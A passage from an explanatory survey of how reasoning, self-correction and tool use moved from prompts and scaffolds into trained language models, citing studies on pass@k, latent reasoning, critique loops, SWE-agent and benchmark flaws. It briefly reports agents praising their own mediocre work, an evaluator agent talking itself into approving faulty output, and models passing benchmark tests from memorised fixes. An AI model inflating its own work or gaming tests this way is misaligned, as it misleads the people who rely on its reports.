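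*What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) points out that a reasoning trace is ordinary text that the model has learned to put in a separate section, and that a line in the system prompt can still control its length. For GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models, the line gives the level of effort, such as "low". To get the maximum effort from DeepSeek's models, one program for running them adds a paragraph telling the model to be very thorough, much like a 2022 prompt. The habit can also be hard to suppress. Ronacher has seen older models, with thinking switched off, write their reasoning into shell commands and discard the output.

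### Adding the prompt back

If a model has already been trained to reason step by step, telling it to do so should add little. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times with an instruction to answer directly, 25 times with an instruction to think step by step, and 25 times with neither instruction.

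Among models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step instruction improved average accuracy over direct answers by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, but by only 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, a gain that could be due to chance. Among reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9% and o4-mini 3.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%. With the instruction, the reasoning models also took 20% to 80% longer, typically an extra 10 to 20 seconds.

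Step-by-step reasoning made Gemini 1.5 Pro less consistently correct, which a single trial per question would not have shown. The share of questions it got right in all 25 trials fell by 17.2%, apparently because longer answers gave it more chances to make mistakes on otherwise easy questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, the share fell by 13.1%.

The gains for the ordinary models are partly due to the comparison with direct answers. Many of these models wrote out some reasoning even when Meincke and colleagues gave no instruction, so the instruction to answer directly suppressed something they already did. By mid-2025, even models not sold as reasoning models had partly learned to reason step by step without being prompted. For the reasoning models, an instruction to answer directly shortens the visible answer but doesn't necessarily stop the model from reasoning beforehand.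 The study therefore shows that the prompt had become redundant for them, but gives little evidence of how they would do with no written reasoning at all. All the models it tested are at least a generation old, and its questions are multiple choice.

### Whether training added the ability or made it reliable

Kojima's suggestion that the ability was there all along became a dispute once developers began training models to reason. Much of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

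pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But given 50 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would still solve only one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared open models, mostly of 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models always solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them once both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems,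 a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that these solutions resembled the ones it was already most likely to write. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but does not give it new ones. In contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces beat its base model at every number of attempts, presumably because the teacher supplied methods the student lacked.

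With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 tries. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reproduced the crossover with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, then counted only attempts in which both the reasoning and the answer were right. On that stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model, most clearly on the 2025 AIME, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

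Luck can't be the whole explanation, though. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25. The crossover also appears in programming, where passing a full set of tests by guessing is very hard. Most likely, base models really do solve some problems that their trained versions miss, but fewer than the pass@k curves suggest.

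Training can lose solutions that the model already had, and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces these losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, a training group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of containing a success, so training rarely reinforces the right approach. Meanwhile, updates from other problems shift the model towards other approaches. With 256 attempts at test time, the base model would have had a 92% chance of solving the same problem. The paper proposes holding the model close to its original behaviour on such problems, which preserved the rare successes in its tests. The narrowing therefore seems to depend at least partly on how developers run the training.

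*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues for a more general trade-off, in which any gain in success on a single attempt reduces success over many attempts. Its mathematical model treats training as changing the probabilities of a fixed set of solution strategies, all of which the base model already uses at least occasionally. This explains the crossover well, but it can't settle whether training ever creates a new strategy, because the set of strategies is fixed by assumption. Experimental results are more mixed, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) notes that later studies found the range of solvable problems growing in some domains and shrinking in others. It also objects to giving one success in hundreds of attempts the same credit as consistent success, and proposes counting the problems a model solves at or above a chosen success rate.

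If training mostly makes likely solutions likelier, it should be possible to get a similar effect from the base model without training it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this with a method that aims to sample each whole response in proportion to p⁴, where p is its probability under the base model. A response that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. There are far too many possible responses to sample from this distribution directly, so the program has the model write a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier point, and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then keeps the old or the new version according to their relative probabilities under the base model. The program does this ten times before moving on to the next block, and it never checks whether the answer is right.

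| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 (competition problems) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The low-temperature row is the most surprising. Lowering the temperature is a standard way to make a model favour the likeliest token at each step. It requires no extra computation, yet it gives about two-thirds of the improvement that reinforcement learning gives on MATH500. Karan and Du's method comes closer to matching reinforcement learning, but it generates nearly nine times the usual number of tokens. Its final responses averaged 679 tokens, almost the same as the trained model's 671 and longer than the base model's 600, although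 nothing in the method favours length. The method's largest advantage over reinforcement learning, on HumanEval with a small Microsoft model called Phi-3.5-mini, is less impressive than it looks because the training run it was compared with had failed, lowering the model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Phi-3.5-mini had also already been through post-training, so it wasn't a base model in the usual sense.

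For small models and modest training runs, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made an existing ability reliable. This still counts as absorption, because the base model needed a sampling program, or hundreds of attempts and something to pick out the right one, while the trained model usually needs a single attempt. We can't extend this conclusion to the largest runs. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base can do, and Microsoft AI's runs lasted thousands of steps, with progress curves that show only single-attempt accuracy. MAI-Thinking-1 does make it less likely that models learn to reason this way only by copying traces from other models.

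### What models solve without writing anything down

To see how much of the reasoning has moved into the forward pass, researchers have to stop the model from writing its steps. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, did this with 907 fairly easy competition problems and randomly generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. He instructed the models to give only a number. For Claude models, he also began the reply with "Answer:" so that the number had to come next.

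A memorised answer looks the same as one the model worked out silently, so Greenblatt had to choose the problems carefully. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80% to 90% of problems from older, well-known competitions without writing out its reasoning, and did no worse on the hard ones than on the easy ones, so Greenblatt discarded them. The random arithmetic is the safest evidence, since the expressions are very unlikely to have appeared anywhere before.

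| No written reasoning | Competition problems | Same, with the problem stated five times | Random arithmetic | Same, with the problem stated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.5% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 19.1% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.3% | 15.7% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
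| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.1% | 53.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% |

Opus 4.5 solved nearly three times as many competition problems as GPT-4 when both had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. When it could reason in writing first, it solved 90.6%, so about half of the problems it could solve still depended on written steps. The improvement in immediate answers doesn't seem to come from training models to reason in writing. GPT-5.1 is a reasoning model, but with its reasoning switched off it did hardly better than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. The differences between developers are larger, and may come from the models' size or pretraining, which the companies don't disclose.

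The columns with repeated problems show that newer models can benefit from extra tokens that add no information, which older models could not do. Repeating the problem gives the network more positions at which to compute before it has to answer. Meaningless filler works about as well for the strongest Claude models. Opus 4.5 rose from 45% to 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem, and rows of dots had nearly the same effect. Dots did nothing for the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2022. When the prompt mentioned filler but didn't include any, the score stayed at 45.8%, so the gain came from the extra tokens rather than the wording. Filler lets a model do more computation in parallel, but it doesn't increase the number of steps that the network's layers can carry out in sequence.

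Questions that chain facts together test those sequential steps more directly. To name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Tesla died, a model has to recall the age before it can look up the element. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) found that GPT-4 answered 9.7% of such two-step questions without writing out any reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% with the help of filler. On three-step questions the figures were 3.9% and 34%, and on four-step questions every model was at or near chance. The Gemini results are less certain than the others because users can't turn its reasoning off. Greenblatt marked an answer wrong whenever the model returned reasoning with it, but Gemini may have done some reasoning that it didn't return. Progress also isn't steady, as Opus 4 did better on these questions than the newer Opus 4.5.

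In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would go on struggling to combine facts silently, and set a test question for the start of 2026: what is the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died? Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got it right in all 128 attempts. Gao's harder question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro got that right 80% of the time with filler, while Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times. Part of the remaining difficulty is recall. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated them, Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-step questions perfectly and four-step questions correctly more than 75% of the time, although it could have done this by matching text in the tables.

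## Self-critique and revision

A model can still get a step wrong when it writes out its steps. In 2023, developers began wrapping models in a loop that prompts for a draft, then a critique of the draft, then a revision. How well the loop works depends heavily on what information the critique is based on.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) relied on the model's own judgement of its drafts. The scaffold prompts the model to give specific feedback on its draft, then to revise the draft using that feedback. This repeats for up to four rounds, or until the model finds that no more changes are needed. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies to its first ones 74.6% of the time. But on school-level maths problems, GPT-4's score only rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. The model mostly failed to notice its errors, and for 94% of the problems ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks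 good". When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in maths was more than five points.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added such a signal. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and it reads its latest notes before trying again. For questions about Wikipedia articles, a program checks the answer against the correct one. In the household tasks of ALFWorld, one version of the scaffold checks for signs that the agent is stuck, such as taking more than 30 actions. For programming, the model writes up to six tests and an interpreter runs them. With this loop, GPT-4's score on the HumanEval programming problems rose from 80% to 91%.

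Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the loop on 50 hard problems in the Rust language. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full loop solved 68%. Without its self-written tests, the model had to judge its code by reading it, and it solved only 52% because it damaged code that already worked. Both loop scores differ from GPT-4 alone by only four problems. Self-written tests can also mislead. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and the loop did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone.

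### Revision without outside feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how removing the outside signal affects self-correction. The model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems, then answers again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds. In one version, a program stops the loop as soon as the answer is correct. In the other, the model gets no outside information and must decide whether to keep its answer.

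| Accuracy (%) | GPT-3.5, maths (GSM8K) | GPT-3.5, common sense | GPT-4, maths (GSM8K) | GPT-4, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 95.5 | 82.0 |
| After one round, no feedback | 75.1 | 38.1 | 91.5 | 79.5 |
| After two rounds, no feedback | 74.7 | 41.8 | 89.0 | 80.0 |
| Loop stops at the correct answer | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.5 | 85.5 |

The last row shows the flaw that Huang and colleagues found in earlier positive results, including Reflexion's on Wikipedia questions. The loop uses the correct answers to decide when to stop, and anyone who had those answers would not need the model. Stopping this way means the loop never changes a right answer to a wrong one, and it gives the model extra tries at the questions it got wrong. The common-sense questions are also multiple choice, so learning that an answer is wrong eliminates an option.

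Huang and colleagues identified two other problems. Some studies compared several rounds of critique with a single answer, although the same computation could have produced several independent answers and a vote. On GSM8K, a debate between copies of ChatGPT that used nine responses scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine answers scored 88.2%. Other studies started with a weak prompt. One of Self-Refine's tasks was to write a sentence that includes a long list of given concepts, and the feedback prompt gave fuller instructions than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

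The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 200 questions, but GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 also did worse after revising. These experiments used only prompting, which left open whether training could do better.

### Training a second attempt

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve competition mathematics problems, then told it that there might be an error and asked it to rewrite its solution. Fine-tuning the model on sessions in which a wrong answer became right, as in STaR, did not improve its second answers. Training it on wrong answers paired with right ones helped only slightly.

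Kumar and colleagues found two reasons. The training sessions contained the original model's mistakes, but the trained model made different ones. The model also learned to repeat its first answer almost unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning also led to nearly unchanged answers, because a good first answer followed by no edit earns as much reward as a real correction.

Their method, SCoRe, trains on the model's own current attempts in two stages. The first rewards only the second answer, while a KL penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The model can therefore improve its reward only by revising better. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

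bonus = α (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant, preferably above 1. The bonus is α when the revision corrects a mistake, −α when it makes a right answer wrong, and 0 when the result is unchanged.

| Gemini 1.5 Flash, competition mathematics | First answer | Second answer | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
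| Untrained | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuned on paired answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Revision improved mostly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. It corrected only slightly more wrong answers than before. SCoRe's second answers scored 2.6 points higher than the 61.8% that reinforcement learning on single answers reached on the first try. Revision helped more on HumanEval, where it raised the score from 52.4% to 64.6%. SCoRe trained the judgement that revision needs, but a program outside the model still had to prompt it to look for an error.

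Reasoning models don't need to be told to critique and revise their work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that checking and backtracking appeared during reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct, properly formatted answers. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in the model's reasoning. In the paper's best-known example, the model stops partway through solving an equation, writes that this is "an aha moment" and starts again. The printed excerpt then repeats the first step and ends before the answer, so it is better evidence that the model rechecks its work than that it corrected a mistake.

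### Whether models now catch their own errors

A model that leaves an error in place may be unable to fix it, or may just not try. To separate these, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contained a wrong solution. In the other, the wrong solution was the beginning of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Tsui defines the blind spot as

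1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Models without reasoning training often failed to correct errors in their own replies that they could correct in a user's message. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 such models, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. DeepSeek-V3 recovered from errors in its own reply 56.7% of the time, or 90.2% with "Wait" added. The related reasoning model R1 recovered 90.8% of the time without it. This is good evidence of absorption, because R1 recovers without the prompt about as often as V3 does with it.

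The difference probably comes from the training data. The typical example in several common fine-tuning datasets contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", but the typical example contains 30 in one large collection of reasoning traces and 170 in another. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76%.

Planted errors are a somewhat artificial test, though. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these appeared in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may be unable to recognise most of the rest, wherever they appear.

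Reasoning models also correct themselves less often than their traces suggest. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tested eight of these models on mathematics problems. After a model reached its first answer, over 90% of its further checks left that answer unchanged. This extra reasoning used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on traces with varying amounts of checking. More checking in the training data raised the accuracy of the models' first answers by an average of 3.75 points, but increased the gain from later corrections by only 0.3 points.

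Their count starts at the first answer, so it misses any mistake the model fixed before then. Models can also correct an error without showing the correction in the trace. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that R1 models answered 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems correctly without correcting the error in the trace. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, more often corrected the error in the trace, doing so in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on competition problems.

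In at least one recent test, models questioned their mistakes much more often than they corrected them. *TuringSpace* (2026) gave models visual puzzles like those websites use to keep out bots. When open reasoning models formed a wrong belief about a picture, they questioned it at least once in 89.4% of attempts but abandoned it in only 7.5%. When they reasoned for longer, they often invented evidence for the original mistake. Training has evidently made models question their work without being told to, but they still often can't tell which of their answers are wrong.

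### Putting the loop back

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that a separate round of critique still helped on every benchmark when they pooled results from five newer models, which suggests that these models haven't fully absorbed self-correction. The gains were largest on logic problems in which a model can easily check a solution against the stated conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% on these, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%, because revision corrected 10.6% of its answers but turned another 9.3% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a vote among several answers, so Huang and colleagues' objection about computation still applies.

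The results for 29 open models are less favourable. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found that always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Zhang gives a simple identity that helps explain such losses:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) R − a H

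In this identity, a is the accuracy of the first answers, R is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and H is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. A model whose first answers are right 95% of the time, and which makes 2% of those right answers wrong, has to correct 38% of its wrong answers to break even. As first answers improve, the scaffold gain can therefore shrink or turn negative even if the model is no better at correcting itself, which is the same problem as with ChatRepair's retry loop.

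A large gain can also be misleading. One small Llama model improved from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K after revising, but 17.4% is far below what that model usually scores. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) points out that a second attempt may score better only because the grading program can now find the answer in the text. Zhang's study counted missing answers as wrong, so this effect may explain some of the Llama model's gain.

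### A separate evaluator

In its March 2026 experiments on building whole applications, Anthropic gave the critique to a separate agent, because agents that judged their own work tended to praise it even when it was plainly mediocre. At first, the evaluator was lenient too, and would find a real fault, then reason its way to approving the work. The engineer read its logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt, and after several rounds it graded reasonably well. Making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. This fits Tsui's finding, since the evaluator receives the work as external input.

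The evaluator also had information beyond the generator's opinion of its own code. It used Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to click through the running application as a user would and to check its database. Before each stage of the build, the two agents agreed on the criteria for calling it finished, and one stage had 27 of them. The evaluator then graded the product's depth, functionality, visual design and code. If any grade was below its threshold, the stage failed and the generator got a list of faults to fix.

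The engineer asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a program for making retro video games. A single agent produced one that looked plausible, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The full scaffold produced a playable game but cost over 20 times as much. The comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect, because the scaffold also included a planner that had turned the one-sentence request into 16 features.

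Opus 4.6 needed the evaluator only for harder work, so the engineer ran it after the generator had finished building instead of after every stage. A browser-based music studio built this way took about four hours and cost $124. The generator tested its work before handing it over, but the evaluator still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In the next round, it found that users couldn't split clips either. The experiments didn't test models after Opus 4.6, so they don't show whether later models still need a second agent to check their work. The evaluator was less useful for judging the music, since Claude can't hear.

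## Tool calling: from wrappers to a trained skill

Anthropic's evaluator found faults in the music studio by using it, but Claude only produced text. A program read that text, operated the browser and sent back the results. All tools work this way. SWE-bench (2025) published the code for mini-SWE-agent, whose loop is short enough to follow in full.

The program sends the model a task and tells it to reply with one shell command inside a marked block. It searches the reply for that block, runs the command in a separate process and adds the output to the conversation as a new message. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes the next command. If a reply contains no block, or more than one, the program runs nothing and sends a reminder of the format. It stops commands that run for too long. If an output is over 10,000 characters, the program passes on only the first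 and last 5,000 and suggests trying a narrower command. The session ends when the model submits its work, after 250 steps, or when the cost reaches $3.

Loops like this have changed little since 2022, but developers now have a very different way of getting a model to write useful calls.

### From worked examples to fine-tuning

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) relied on handwritten examples in the prompt of how someone might answer questions using Wikipedia. There were six examples for questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) and three for checking claims (FEVER). Each step in an example consisted of a thought, an action and the result. The model, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, could search for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. A program carried out each action and inserted the result.

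The benefit was modest. PaLM judged 60.9% of the claims correctly this way, compared with 56.3% using a chain of thought and no tools. On HotpotQA it did slightly worse with tools, scoring 27.4% compared with 29.4%. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the HotpotQA failures and attributed 23% to searches that found nothing useful and 47% to faulty reasoning. A common fault was that the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

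The model may also have been copying the examples more than reasoning about what to do. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that success in household tasks depended mainly on how closely the examples resembled the new task. Even replacing words with synonyms could disrupt the model's performance.

Training was already the better method for smaller models. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters on 3,000 sessions that had ended in a correct answer. ReAct went from the worst of the four methods they tried when these models were only prompted to the best after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model also did better than the 62-billion-parameter model did with any of the four prompting methods.

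Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, found a way to produce training examples with very little human work. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it a few demonstrations of each of five tools, among them a calculator, a calendar and a Wikipedia search. The model inserted possible tool calls throughout ordinary web text, and a program ran them. Schick and colleagues then kept only the calls that satisfied

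L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the model's loss in predicting the next words given both the call and its result. L⁻ is its loss without the result, either with the call alone or with no call, whichever is lower. The threshold τ sets how much a call has to help. In a sentence about 400 participants out of 1,400, for example, a calculator call that returns 0.29 makes "29%" easier to predict. Including the call alone in L⁻ matters because the wording of a call can reveal the answer even if the result adds nothing.

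After the model was fine-tuned on the text containing these calls, it wrote calls without demonstrations. It marked the end of each call with an arrow, and the program paused the model, ran the tool and inserted the result. When tested on completing factual statements, the model called a question-answering tool 98.1% of the time and did better than GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger. The tool was a language model trained to answer factual questions, so much of the knowledge came from the tool.

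Toolformer's weights only partly determined when it called a tool. In these tests, the program started a call whenever the opening marker was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, even when another token was more likely. The program also allowed only one call per input, to prevent the model from calling tools endlessly, so the model couldn't use one result to decide what to look up next.

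In June 2023, OpenAI added function calling to its API. Developers could now list their own functions for a model to call, and OpenAI had fine-tuned the models to recognise when to call one and to write the call in a standard format. Developers no longer had to write example sessions like those in ReAct, and the models could use functions they had never seen in training because the prompt described them.

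### Learning tool use by trial and error

Fine-tuning on examples teaches a model what a good call looks like, but not which calls help it solve a problem. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3, released in April 2025, to call tools in the middle of its reasoning, but has published few details. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a full description of a similar method, used at ByteDance to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve competition mathematics problems with a Python interpreter.

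Training began with a collection of written reasoning traces. An automated procedure replaced calculations done by hand with code and its output, and traces that no longer reached the right answer were discarded. Fine-tuning on the rest taught the model the basic format. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model reasoned in text until it closed a block of code. The training program then paused the model, ran the code in an isolated environment, inserted the output or error message, and let the model continue. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else, with no extra reward for writing code that ran. The learning algorithm was PPO, an older relative of GRPO that compares each attempt's reward with a learned estimate instead of the group's average.

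Feng and colleagues left the interpreter's output out of the training loss. The model therefore learned when to write code, what to write and how to respond to the result, but it wasn't trained to predict the result, which still came from the interpreter.

The trained model solved 67.0% of the problems on the 2024 AIME after 400 training steps, while a version trained without the interpreter reached 40.0% after 1,080. Part of that gap comes from the interpreter, which doesn't make arithmetic errors. A more informative comparison is with the same model before reinforcement learning, when it also had the interpreter. It scored 40.9% after fine-tuning alone, so reinforcement learning added 26 points. Some of this gain is probably better mathematics, but the model's use of the tool also changed. After reinforcement learning, nearly 98% of its responses included code. It began coding earlier,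 and its programs were almost five times as long. Its responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000 because code replaced long calculations.

The model also learned to respond to errors. In one example, its program failed because it called a function that the program didn't define. The model read the error message, wrote "Oops" and added the definition. Feng and colleagues treat this as a new behaviour because the training data had no examples made to teach code correction. However, the data came from reasoning traces, and Tsui counted many words like "wait" in such traces. The model may have learned the habit of correcting itself from written reasoning and then applied it to code.

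### SWE-agent and its 100-line successor

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a scaffold once had to do to make tools usable. It tested GPT-4 Turbo on real software issues and found that the model worked poorly in an ordinary Linux shell. The shell had no simple command for changing a few lines of a file and gave no warning after a bad edit. Searches with standard commands could fill the context window with irrelevant matches.

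Yang and colleagues designed an interface for the model, with its own commands for searching, viewing and editing. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 18.0% with this interface and 11.0% with only a shell. Without a worked demonstration in the prompt, the shell-only figure was 7.3%. They then removed or changed parts of the interface one at a time. A year later, the same team released mini-SWE-agent, which has none of those parts.

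| Function | SWE-agent, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo's score after the change (18.0% with the full interface) | mini-SWE-agent, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Command that replaces a range of lines | 10.3% without it | Model writes shell commands or a script |
| Catch broken edits | Program rejects edits with syntax errors | 15.0% without it | Model runs the code and reads the error |
| Search the code | Commands that list up to 50 matches | 15.7% without them | Model uses the shell's search commands |
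| View a file | Window of 100 lines | 12.7% when shown the whole file | Model chooses which lines to print |
| Limit the history | Only the last five outputs stay in full | 15.0% with the full history | Program keeps everything |
| Show how it's done | Worked demonstration | 16.3% without it | Short examples of commands |

The smaller differences amount to five to nine of the 300 issues and could be chance. But the editing command clearly mattered, because without it the rest of the interface was no better than a plain shell. A badly designed tool could also be worse than none. When Yang and colleagues tried a search that showed one match at a time, as a text editor does for people, the score fell to 12.0%, because GPT-4 Turbo went through every match and used up its budget.

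GPT-4 Turbo also had trouble recovering from mistakes. Just over half of its sessions on the full benchmark included at least one failed edit. Its attempts to make an edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but that rate dropped to 57.2% after one failure. Runs of failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the issues it didn't resolve on SWE-bench Lite.

In July 2025, SWE-bench announced that mini-SWE-agent had resolved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, and it later scored above 74% with newer models. The SWE-agent team wrote of its earlier tools and interfaces that "a lot of this is not needed at all to build a useful agent", and attributed this to more capable models. The team also recommends mini-SWE-agent to anyone training a model, so that the model doesn't become too specialised to one scaffold.

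The 100 lines cover only the agent's main loop. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the whole package at about 9,000 lines. The prompt used for SWE-bench also recommends finding the relevant files, writing a script that reproduces the problem, editing the code, then running the script again and testing unusual cases. It includes examples of editing commands. The loop still shortens long outputs, which was one of the aims of the 2024 interface. The team removed most of the special commands but kept some guidance and some control over what the model reads.

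The 2024 and 2025 scores come from different sets of issues, so the rise from 18% to 65% doesn't measure how much the models improved. A leaderboard that uses nearly the same loop for every model gives a better idea of how much scores now depend on the model. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), scores with mini-SWE-agent range from 7.8% for Cohere's Command A to 97.0% for Claude Opus 5.

Vals AI's *SWE-bench*, an earlier leaderboard, also allows a rough test of whether restoring the old tools helps. It gave models SWE-agent's special tools, and GPT-5 solved 83.5% of the issues that would take a person less than 15 minutes. With only a shell, GPT-5 solved 84% of them, a difference of about one issue in 194. This is the result to expect if GPT-5 had learned to do what the tools once did, but the two runs may have differed in other ways, and short issues leave the least room for tools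 to help.

SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82), mostly tests that reject correct solutions or check for features that the issue never mentions. A model that scores 97% on the benchmark's 500 problems must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones, which is hard to do from the issue alone.

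Memory probably explains some of those passes. All of the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some problems. On one problem, GPT-5.2 recalled a project's release notes, which named a parameter that the hidden tests required. Such recall also weakens the case that special tools are unnecessary, because a model that remembers where the fix goes has less need for a good search command. Vals AI stopped running new models on the benchmark in September 2026 because scores had become too high to distinguish the models.

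### The shell as the preferred tool

Tests on other kinds of work suggest the same conclusion. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared tool interfaces on 174 tasks in a simulated software company and 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and law. In one condition, the model could call only a fixed catalogue of functions, as in OpenAI's 2023 design. In another, it could only write programs that called those functions. The other two conditions in the table gave it a shell, one with the catalogue and one without. Scores include credit for partly completed tasks.

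| Average score (%) | Company, Claude Opus 4.8 | Company, GPT-5.5 | Professional work, Claude Opus 4.8 | Professional work, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue only | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Programs that call the catalogue | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
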